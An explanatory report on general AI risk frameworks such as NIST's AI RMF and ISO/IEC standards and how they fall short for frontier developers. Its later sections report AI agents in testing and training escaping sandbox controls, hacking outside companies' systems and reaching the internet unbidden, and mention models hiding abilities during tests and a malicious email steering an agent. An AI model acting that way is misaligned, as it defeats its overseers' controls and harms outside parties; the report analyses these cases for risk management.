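# General AI risk frameworks and frontier models: where they fall short and how they are adapted to catastrophic risk

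## General AI risk frameworks and the developers of frontier models

A risk management standard describes how an organisation should find, weigh and reduce the risks in its work. Engineers, banks and hospitals have used such standards for decades, and in 2023 standards bodies began to publish versions for artificial intelligence. Two of the best known are the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. Both are general frameworks, meaning they are written for organisations of any size in any sector.

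A few companies train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Many researchers and officials fear that such models could contribute to catastrophes. Standards bodies, legislators and the companies themselves disagree about whether general AI risk frameworks are also adequate for these developers.

### The risk management process

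*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk management as the activities that eliminate a risk or reduce its likelihood and severity to an acceptable level. Standards differ in their wording, but most share five steps: set the scope and criteria, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them and treat them. To see how the steps fit together, suppose a retailer receives 20,000 job applications a year and wants an AI tool to read them and pass the most promising to its recruiters.

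The retailer first sets the scope by writing down what the tool is for (a first sift of applications for shop and warehouse jobs), what it is not for (promotions or dismissals), who will operate it and whom it will affect. How a tool is used often matters more than how sophisticated it is. For example, the US regulator of national banks tells its examiners that a simple rules-based program authorized to start payments could pose a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

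At the same stage, the retailer sets its risk criteria, which it will later use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. For example, it might require the tool's pass rate for women to be at least 80% of its pass rate for men. The retailer should set this figure before it sees any results, because otherwise it could choose one that the tool already meets.

Next, the retailer identifies what could go wrong and how. If its managers favoured men in the past, a tool that learns from their decisions may rank women lower. Qualified women would then miss out on jobs, and the retailer would face lawsuits. Applicants might hide text in their CVs that steers the tool. The supplier might change the underlying model without notice.

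Analysis means estimating how likely each of these events is and how bad it would be. For the bias problem the retailer can run the tool on 5,000 old applications and count. Say the tool passes 30% of the men and 21% of the women. Evaluation is then a comparison with the criterion: 21 divided by 30 is 70%, which falls short of 80%, so the risk is not acceptable as it stands. (The AI field also uses "evaluation" for a test of what a model can or tends to do. A test of that kind belongs to the analysis step.)

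The remaining step is treatment. The retailer could abandon the tool or add controls, which are measures that reduce a risk, such as removing data that stands in for an applicant's sex or having recruiters reread a sample of the rejected applications. After adding controls, it measures again. If the tool now passes 28% of men and 25% of women, the ratio is 89% and the tool meets the criterion. Some unfairness probably remains, and a manager has to accept or refuse this residual risk.

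Most standards add work that runs alongside all five steps: consulting the people concerned, keeping records, and monitoring the system once it is in use. When the supplier updates the model, the retailer has to test it again. Testing is easy for the retailer in one respect, because it has thousands of past applications to test against.

### The NIST framework

Congress directed NIST to produce the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Despite its name, the act is dated 1 January 2021 in the US Code notes that Counsel Stack reproduces, because Congress passed it as one division of a larger statute. NIST (2021) asked the public for information in July 2021, issued a concept paper that December and published two drafts in 2022, both before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed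 over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview. NIST released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) on 26 January 2023, about eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

NIST describes the framework in its executive summary as voluntary, "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". It is meant for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems, which includes both a retailer that uses an AI tool and the company that trained the model inside it. The first part of the document explains how to think about AI risk and lists safety as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, along with reliability, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. The framework can also apply to catastrophes, because it expressly includes low-probability, high-impact risks and harms to society as a whole.

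The second part, which NIST calls the Core, contains the practical guidance. It has four functions, each divided into categories and subcategories. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, a web summary, gives totals of 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | Work it covers | Categories | Subcategories | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and a culture of attention to risk | 6 | 19 | Naming the manager who can stop the tool |
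| Map | Establishing the context and identifying risks | 5 | 18 | Recording that the tool is for first sifts only |
| Measure | Analysing and tracking risks | 4 | 22 | Comparing pass rates for men and women |
| Manage | Ranking risks and acting on them | 4 | 13 | Retraining the tool, or dropping it |

The functions cover roughly the same work as the five steps. Map covers scope and identification, Measure corresponds to analysis, and Manage combines much of evaluation with treatment. Govern has no single counterpart among the steps. It applies across the whole organisation and at every stage, while an organisation can carry out the other three functions separately for each AI system.

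The categories and subcategories describe outcomes, and NIST lets users decide how to achieve them. The first category, Govern 1, is that an organisation's policies and practices for AI risk are "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively" (as reproduced in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, 2025). Its subcategories are more specific, such as understanding the legal requirements and keeping an inventory of AI systems. A separate Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. Even the subcategories, though, contain no figure like the retailer's 80%. An organisation sets its own or takes one from a law or from a profile, a supplement that adds detail to the framework for one sector, technology or kind of risk.

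### The current version

As of early December 2026, NIST had not published a revised or renamed version of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, so version 1.0 was still current after almost four years. NIST says on the framework's main page that it is revising the document. One purpose of the revision is political, since the White House asked in July 2025 for the removal of references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Since 2023 NIST has published supplements to the framework, including a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure.

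Readers of recent NIST publications will find the term "super intelligence", or SI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the technology and its legal definition stay the same. Dickey adds in *AI by any other name* that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents, so both terms will remain in use. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition to Congress.

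NIST quickly adopted the term. Its topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, although the AI Risk Management Framework appears there under its old name. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a notice about a draft on technology risk in general, listed super intelligence beside cybersecurity and privacy. In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft "SI report" on attacks against machine learning systems. Later that month it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments until 22 February on a draft about uplift, the added ability a model gives its user.

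None of these documents replaces the AI RMF. The new term "super intelligence" does not single out more powerful systems. In US federal documents it now also covers the retailer's sifting tool, whereas in AI safety writing "superintelligence" usually means a system far beyond human ability.

### The ISO and IEC standards

Outside the United States, and in many large companies within it, the reference documents come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes some of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO 31000, last revised in 2018, is the general standard and applies to any risk an organisation might face. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, applies the same process to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI.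 An outside auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements, but the certificate covers how the company works, not whether a particular model is safe. ISO/IEC Guide 51, from 2014, comes from product safety and gives the writers of other standards guidance on dealing with hazards to people, property and the environment.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the effect can be good or bad and the objectives are the organisation's. Guide 51 defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. NIST's definition falls between the two, because it combines probability with the size of the consequences but allows the consequences to be positive.

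The difference matters for a company about to release a powerful model. Under the ISO 31000 definition, the company's risks include a late launch and a lost market as well as an accident, and harm to strangers counts to the extent that avoiding it is one of the company's objectives. Under Guide 51, harm to people counts whoever suffers it, and commercial gain cannot offset it in the measure of risk. The two also differ on how to treat risk. ISO 31000 allows an organisation to accept a risk or transfer it, for example by buying insurance, which protects the company's finances but not the victims. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues use the term "mitigation" instead of "treatment". They take the order of steps from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 but give Guide 51 priority on content, because they regard protecting human life as the main objective in frontier AI.

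That is a sensible choice for catastrophic risk, but it would suit the retailer less well, because its tool can treat people unfairly without injuring anyone. Guide 51 also calls for combining probability and severity but does not specify how. The simplest method is to multiply them, which makes a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten deaths equal to a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 10,000 deaths. Both come to an expected 0.01 deaths, but many people would not accept that they are equally bad.

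### Frontier developers and catastrophic risk

The term "frontier model" has no settled definition. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded that year. The Forum defines frontier models as large models that can be used for many different tasks and are more capable than the best existing models. Read literally, this covers only the next generation of models and excludes all existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues use "frontier" and "general-purpose" almost interchangeably, which includes many smaller models. The term usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, including those already on the market.

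Few companies can train frontier models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and a handful of Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are close behind. Several of these companies have published their own safety frameworks for severe risks. Most other organisations that the AI RMF addresses, such as retailers, buy or adapt these developers' models.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm to people or society, such as mass deaths. Some laws define it more narrowly, but most discussions focus on the same few dangers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, much as the government already classifies nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

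The worry about weapons is that a model could give someone without the necessary training enough help to make a biological or chemical weapon. The worry about cyberattacks is that a model could find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, on a scale that disables power grids or hospitals. Loss of control refers to AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people can no longer stop or correct, and it can happen without a malicious user. Experts disagree widely about how probable each of these risks is, especially loss of control.

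The list has changed little since 2023, when Ee and colleagues cited proposals in Congress to study AI's role in making bioweapons, and officials' concerns about cyberattacks and election interference. Frontier models also carry ordinary risks, such as the deceptive content and biased outputs that Ziosi and colleagues mention. If the retailer's tool runs on a frontier model, the bias in its rankings may have begun with the developer. A frontier developer therefore has to manage, in the same model, both the risks that general frameworks routinely address and risks that could kill large numbers of people.

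Ee and colleagues considered the NIST framework a reasonable starting point for frontier developers. They compared three approaches, based on the activities an organisation must perform, the stages of a model's development, and the methods attackers use. They recommended starting with the first because the AI RMF and the guidance developing around it already supplied much of the detail. They also wanted NIST or the Frontier Model Forum to determine which of the framework's categories matter most for frontier developers, a decision that version 1.0 leaves to each company.

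## The argument that frontier developers need their own guidance

By the end of 2023, several groups of researchers had concluded that frontier developers need guidance of their own on top of general frameworks such as the AI RMF. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. General frameworks address every organisation and many kinds of harm, and they rank none of those harms first.
2. Frontier developers create hazards that most users of AI do not.
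3. Managing these hazards means choosing priorities, thresholds and how strict the safeguards should be, and the general text leaves those choices open.
4. Developers who make the choices alone will make them unevenly or too weakly.

If all four hold, frontier developers need a specialised supplement to the general frameworks.

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) made part of this case while NIST was still drafting its AI Risk Management Framework. A February 2023 revision credited NIST with prompting users to think about harm to society as a whole, but found that the framework discussed catastrophic risk mainly as a challenge and gave little detailed guidance. The paper proposed a profile of the framework for general-purpose AI. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) went further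 and urged policymakers to start work on safety standards that frontier developers might be legally required to follow.

Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in October 2023, Ee and colleagues argued that the AI RMF needed a specialised framework to complement it. They pointed out that the US government, frontier developers and leading scientists had all voiced fears of catastrophe, while the AI RMF was written for a much broader audience and range of concerns.

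### Generality by design

NIST kept the AI RMF general on purpose, to give "flexibility to organizations of all sizes and in all sectors". It therefore cannot cover the work of a handful of companies in much depth. If it did, a retailer that uses AI to screen job applications would have to read through pages on nerve agents to find the advice on bias. Barrett and colleagues likewise worried that too much detail for one industry could make their own proposals unusable in others, so for version 1.0 they offered NIST only small additions that would not impose unreasonable costs. They left the harder material for a later profile.

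NIST writes in the AI RMF that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention, so the premise that general frameworks rank no harm first is also slightly too strong. However, NIST does not say which subcategories a developer facing such risks should start with.

NIST planned from the beginning for the AI RMF to be supplemented by profiles. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) gives hiring and fair housing profiles as examples, and a NIST slide presentation on the framework gives large language models as an example of a profile that cuts across sectors. Defenders of the framework can therefore fairly say that its generality is not a defect, and that it has not failed just because it lacks a chapter on bioweapons. This does not weaken the case for a frontier profile, which is the kind of addition that NIST invited.

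### Hazards that begin with the developer

The retailer and the developer may rely on the same model, but the retailer decides what its tool does with a CV, while the developer decides what data the model learns from, how to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy) and whether to release the model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives several reasons why developers cannot manage these hazards as older industries managed theirs. Aviation became safer by learning from crashes, but some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. New abilities can appear suddenly, before safeguards exist. A model might hide dangerous abilities during a test or get around the restrictions on its use. Competition also rewards companies that put speed before safety. The retailer has little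 reason to worry about these problems, apart from competition.

The distinction between developers and users is not clear-cut, however. Ziosi and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Google both build AI systems and provide services based on them, and that other companies retrain existing models for new purposes. Many harms emerge only after someone has built a model into an application, so a supplement addressed only to a few well-known companies would miss some of them. But developers often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside has access, and at that stage no downstream company can catch a problem.

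Guidance based on the role a company plays would address both difficulties. The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 instead used the same text, including a promise to protect model weights, for companies with very different businesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) notes that some of the signatories largely do not develop models, and recommends that future commitments name either specific companies or a specific layer of the supply chain.

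### The choices that the general text leaves open

Two organisations can follow the same subcategory of the AI RMF with very different degrees of care. A small company might reasonably protect its AI system with ordinary cybersecurity, while Ee and colleagues thought that some future frontier models could need national security measures, such as keeping computers physically disconnected from outside networks. A developer can't tell from the wording of the subcategories which level of protection it needs. The subcategories also lack guidance on thresholds and priorities, for which Ee and colleagues referred developers to a Berkeley draft that singled out nine activities.

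A defender of general standards can reply that a process standard deliberately leaves blanks, because it covers only how to reach a decision. A frontier developer knows its models better than any standards body does, and a threshold published in January 2023 would probably be out of date by now.

But the retailer does not set its criteria alone. Its 80% criterion matches a rule of thumb that US regulators have used for hiring tests since the 1970s, and a rejected applicant can take the retailer to court. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier developers mostly write their own thresholds and apply them differently, which makes it hard for regulators and customers to understand the risks or the companies' decisions. Any delay also hurts the developer, while a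 catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, so the developer has a reason to choose a lenient threshold even when it understands the risk well.

### The White House commitments

The commitments of July 2023 gave researchers an early chance to see what developers would promise when they were free to choose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Ee and colleagues used the AI RMF to look for gaps in the commitments. They set aside a promise to use AI for society's greatest challenges, which was too general to count as risk management, and matched each of the other seven commitments to NIST's subcategories. For example, they matched security testing before release to subcategories in Govern, Map and Measure. They treated a category as covered if at least one of its subcategories had a match, a method they acknowledged was crude.

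By this measure, the commitments matched all but one category in each of Map and Measure. In Manage, the only match came from the commitment to develop watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content. The commitment to protect model weights matched nothing in the AI RMF, so Ee and colleagues assigned it to NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework.

They drew attention to three gaps:

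- **Risk culture.** The companies promised little about clear internal processes, staff with the power to manage risk, or leaders who answer for the results.
- **Review before deployment.** The companies promised to test their models, but they did not say that a bad result would delay or stop a release.
- **Monitoring after deployment.** The text contained no plan for watching models in use and responding to incidents, although it did provide for outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

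Ee and colleagues also sorted the commitments by stage of development. Most applied late in the process, around testing, and few concerned early decisions such as the choice of training data.

All three gaps concern outcomes already in NIST's AI RMF. The general text was good enough to show what the companies had left out, so the exercise is weak evidence that the text is inadequate. It is better evidence for the fourth premise, because the companies, when free to choose, chose to test and publish but avoided rules that would bind their later decisions. Even that evidence needs some caution, since the commitments filled only three pages and nobody presented them as a complete programme.

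The White House also did not create any way to check whether companies kept their word. Wang and colleagues later tried to do this from outside. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the public documents of all 16 eventual signatories up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing in public would also score zero, so the figures measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Some points also took almost no effort to earn, since companies that make no audio or images could score full marks for watermarking them.

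### What has happened to the three gaps

Since the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 12 developers have published safety frameworks for severe risks. Stelling and colleagues scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Risk culture has improved least. The median score for governance was 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors.

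Review before deployment has advanced further, at least on paper. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers now compare test results with capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stated safeguards or a halt. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also calls for them to explain why they decided to release a model. But Stelling and colleagues found that most of the company frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Outsiders know even less about how developers decide to use a new model internally.

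Both NIST's voluntary profile for generative AI and the EU Code now call for developers to monitor their models after release. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised statistics on how people use their models. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that duties to report incidents were still uneven across jurisdictions, with mandatory reporting concentrated in the EU. Only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to any visible response.

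This record supports the premise that developers fill the gaps unevenly. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear explanation. Their scores have limits, since they cover what companies wrote rather than what they did, and a young industry would be expected to fall short of criteria drawn from much older ones. The wording still matters because a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large frontier developer violates its own framework, and it is hard to show that a company has violated a promise only to "consider" a pause.

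### Missing guidance or poor application

The same record also supports the view that frontier developers may not need new guidance. If the AI RMF already covers risk culture, review and monitoring, perhaps they should apply existing guidance instead. It is also possible that nobody yet knows how to manage some of these risks, in which case neither better guidance nor more diligence would be enough.

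*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* offers a way to compare these diagnoses. For each step of the risk management process, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature, described what established standards call for and what developers do, and listed the open questions. They assign each problem to one of three types and name the people best placed to work on it, but they propose no solutions.

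**No scientific consensus** means experts do not agree on an answer. One example is "unlearning", techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. They suppress the knowledge in most situations, but attackers can often bring it back, and researchers do not yet know how to make the removal last.

**Conflict with established risk management** means that frontier AI and the older methods do not fit together. Sometimes the established method is hard to apply to a model. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, designers should remove a hazard if they can, then add guards, and rely on warnings last. The closest equivalent to removing a hazard from a model is filtering its training data. Filtering may keep a model ignorant of complex scientific subjects, but it seems not to work for simpler tendencies such as toxic language, so a developer cannot assume that the first option is the most dependable.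 In other cases, developers have departed from the established method, for instance by judging whether a risk is acceptable from what a model can do instead of from the likelihood and severity of harm.

**Poor implementation** means that experts broadly agree on what to do but organisations do it badly or not at all. For example, a developer should consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, yet most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

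The paper contains 39 problems. It gives no totals, but a count by step and type comes out as follows:

| Step | Conflict with established risk management | Poor implementation | No scientific consensus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Identification | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysis | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| **Total** | **19** | **12** | **8** | **39** |

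Only 12 of the 39 problems that Ziosi and colleagues identify come from poor application of existing standards. Another 19 are conflicts, which developers cannot resolve by following those standards more carefully. This favours a supplement, but a more ambitious one than a list of priority subcategories. It would have to change some methods and connect the new ones developers have adopted, such as capability thresholds, to actual harm. Much of that work comes before any drafting. The paper names standards bodies among those who should act on only four of the 19 conflicts, whereas it names developers for nearly every problem.

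A supplement would help with the 12 implementation problems where the existing wording is vague. It would help less where companies have little reason to act, and four of the 12 explicitly mention incentives, including those on independent assessment and post-deployment monitoring. Voluntary guidance can still have some force because courts and insurers may expect companies to make reasonable use of NIST's guidance as part of due care, as Barrett and colleagues pointed out in 2022. But a company that doesn't want to report its incidents can ignore a voluntary supplement as easily as it ignores the AI RMF.

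The count is a rough guide, because the problems differ greatly in importance and other experts might dispute the type assigned to each. Ziosi and colleagues describe the list as illustrative, both in the paper and in the online version they maintain, and warn that a short list may mean only that people understand an area poorly. Some of the 29 authors also have a stake in the answer. Jessica Newman and Nada Madkour, who worked on *Open Problems*, also co-wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a supplement that adapts the NIST and ISO/IEC guidance for developers of such models.

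A larger limitation is that the paper leaves out governance and security, including risk culture and the protection of model weights. The scores for company frameworks suggest that good governance practices exist but most companies have not adopted them. A developer that copied the best of its peers would score 75% on governance, while the median is 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, even combining the best of all the frameworks would yield only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that methods for analysing frontier risks may still be under development.

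That fits the table, where five of the eight problems without scientific consensus concern analysis. Nobody drafting guidance can solve those problems yet. A supplement can require developers to state their assumptions and uncertainty, but its sections on testing will need to be revised far more often than the AI RMF has been. In their 2022 proposals, Barrett and colleagues looked for additions that would remain usable for about ten years. That is realistic for guidance on who may stop a release or what records to keep, but much less so for guidance on how to test a model.

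## Setting the scope for a model with no single purpose

Before testing a model for risks, a developer has to decide what the model is for, who will use it and where the developer's responsibility ends. Safety standards use three concepts to do this. **Intended use** is the use that a supplier describes in its specifications and instructions. **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** is use that the supplier did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. The **system boundary** defines which parts and activities the risk assessment covers.

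An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, shows why standards begin with intended use. Suppose the maker intends trained nurses to use the pump on hospital wards to give painkillers to adults. Most of the hazards follow from that use. Strong painkillers can stop a patient's breathing, so too fast a flow can kill. Hospitals move patients between wards, so the pump has to keep running on a battery. Nurses are often tired and rushed, and one will eventually enter 10 instead of 1.0. A relative might press the dose button for a sleeping patient. The maker intends neither act but can foresee both, and can build in a dose limit. The boundary includes the pump, its software and its tubing, but not the choice of drug, which is left to the hospital.

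AI standards follow the same order. Under the NIST framework, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, organisations should specify why they are developing a system, what it requires, whom it concerns and which features of its setting will matter. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that an organisation also determine its role, for example as a producer that develops AI, a provider that offers it as a product or service, or a customer that uses it. The retailer can do all this quickly for its sifting tool.

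### What a general-purpose model leaves undefined

The intended use of a frontier model is something like "any lawful task that a person can describe", which is too broad to identify particular hazards. The people affected are also hard to list. For autonomous vehicles, the standard IEEE 7010 names drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates, among others. A similar list for a frontier model would include almost everyone, because a biological attack aided by the model could harm people who have never used AI.

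The model's abilities are not fixed either. They depend on how people prompt it and which tools and other software they connect to it, so its limits are harder to measure than a pump's maximum flow. Ziosi and colleagues point to research showing that a model may have less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools in tests than in later use. A developer can therefore report its test results accurately and still underestimate what the model can do.

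The overlap between developers and users also makes the boundary hard to draw. One company may train a model, a second run it on its servers, and a third retrain it for recruitment software that the retailer buys. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, calls on governments to make developers, hosting services, deployers and users each secure the systems they control. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves out faults that arise only when the parts work together. There is no standard way to list an AI product's dependencies or record who is responsible for the connections between them, although some researchers have proposed inventories called AI bills of materials.

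A company can set the scope quickly by using its system's official category. The EU's AI Act sorts systems partly by level of risk, and the UK has favoured sorting by sector. But a general-purpose model fits several sectors and risk levels at once, and a company may describe its system in whatever way puts it in the category with the lightest requirements.

Ziosi and colleagues class the boundary problem as a conflict with established risk management. They class the neglect of foreseeable misuse as poor implementation, which is debatable because they also describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature. Developers have some guidance, including the Berkeley profile's advice on foreseeable misuse, but they can't copy a finished procedure from the medical device field.

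### Altered weights and added tools

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and someone else retrains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then shares it. The developer did not intend this but could have foreseen it, because people often retrain published models and some will want to remove the refusals. The developer's risk assessment should therefore cover the altered model, even though the developer cannot control it.

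The maker of a medical pump can control most of what it must foresee because it can recall faulty pumps from hospitals, but nobody can recall model weights from private computers. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* listed the difficulty of stopping the spread of a model's capabilities as one of its main concerns. A developer that takes foreseeable misuse seriously has to assess the model before publication as if the safeguards had already been removed, for instance by retraining a copy itself. Even then, it will not anticipate every alteration. In ISO/IEC 42001's terms, a stranger who alters the model becomes a producer, but the standard does not bind anyone who has not adopted it.

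Tools added after an assessment can also create new risks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Suppose a developer assesses an agent that reads a customer's email and drafts replies, and six months later the customer connects it to a bank account. The model's weights are the same, but a malicious message in the inbox can now cost the customer money.

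Established practice is to reassess the system after any significant change. But the developer may not know about the change, and the customer probably cannot test the model in any depth. The developer can narrow the gap by testing with stronger tools than it supplies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares company policies in *Common Elements* (2025). *Common Elements* lists an intention to test models without underestimating their full capabilities, and a timetable for tests, for example during training and before and after deployment. Such testing works for tools that already exist. For later ones, the developer can at least state which kinds of tool its assessment assumes, so that a customer who adds another kind knows the assessment no longer applies.

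### Trouble before release

A model can also cause harm when it has no customers and nobody is misusing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or while the company's own staff are using it, a concern that stopped being hypothetical in 2026.

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of models whose safeguards it had reduced for the test. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI reports that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The models also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for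 several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

OpenAI's second pause is the clearest example of how a boundary can fail. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task during training was supposed to use an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected training run and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The wider pause began around 25 September, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had barred internet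 access from frontier training altogether by the time it announced in late October that work had resumed. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

The boundary explains much more here than intended use or misuse, because the company was training its own model and no outsider took part. In its safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Because the company had written these assumptions down, it could say which one had failed and what it needed to check before resuming. That counts in favour of the old practice of stating the boundary first.

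Unlike a pump, an AI agent can look for ways around its limits. An agent rewarded for completing a search may try any route that works, including routes its developers did not know existed. Writing "no internet access" in a scope document is therefore only the start, and the developer has to keep trying to break that limit to find out whether it holds.

The general NIST framework also covers design and development, whereas the company frameworks have been more closely tied to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches the High capability threshold, and also during development once it reaches the Critical threshold. But a model can find a vulnerability in a network without reaching the Critical threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external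 deployment, in effect giving the same model three scopes. The company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### Fixed lists and systematic searches

Once a developer has set the scope, international standards prescribe a systematic search for sources of risk, the events they could lead to, and the causes and consequences of those events. The standards give no fixed list of dangers, but company frameworks usually begin with one. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the standards, and identified predefined risks as a distinctive feature of the company frameworks. The usual risks are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI's Frontier Governance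 Framework, published in May 2026, also covers harmful manipulation.

A list of a few severe dangers lets a small team build demanding tests for them, and it makes companies easier to compare. With an open search, by contrast, a hurried team could fill its risk register with late launches, biased outputs and lawsuits, never consider biological weapons, and still claim to have followed the procedure.

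Developers who use a list may not look for anything that isn't on it. Lists also tend to include abilities and kinds of harm but little about circumstances. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks focus on what models can do and, to some extent, how they tend to behave. The frameworks are less systematic in covering affordances, meaning what a particular setting allows a model to do. Cyberattack was already a standard entry when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but even a perfect measurement of their hacking ability would not have revealed that the test environment had a way out.

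A developer could use both approaches, starting with the list and then searching for risks it leaves out. Similarly, the 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues recommends that future standards for frontier AI require developers to explain how they will identify both known and new risks, and to set criteria for which risks fall within scope, such as plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy. Measurability is a questionable criterion because it could exclude risks that nobody yet knows how to test for.

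### Whether hazard studies can find new dangers

One of several methods engineers use to search for hazards systematically is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes each important quantity in a design and applies guidewords to it, such as "no", "more" and "less". For the pump, "more flow" prompts the team to consider an overdose and "no flow" a blocked tube, and the team traces the causes and consequences of each. The method depends on knowing what the design is meant to do, because every hazard it finds is a departure from that intention. If a developer intends a model to know as much chemistry as possible, it is hard to say what "more" than intended would mean.

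HAZOP suits the equipment around the model much better than the model itself, because a training environment has a definite design, with set permissions, network connections and alarms. Applying the guideword "more" to network access leads to the question of what happens if the model reaches the live internet, and applying "no" to monitoring raises the possibility that nobody notices. The right guidewords are easy to pick after an incident, but a team working in advance would have hundreds of combinations to examine.

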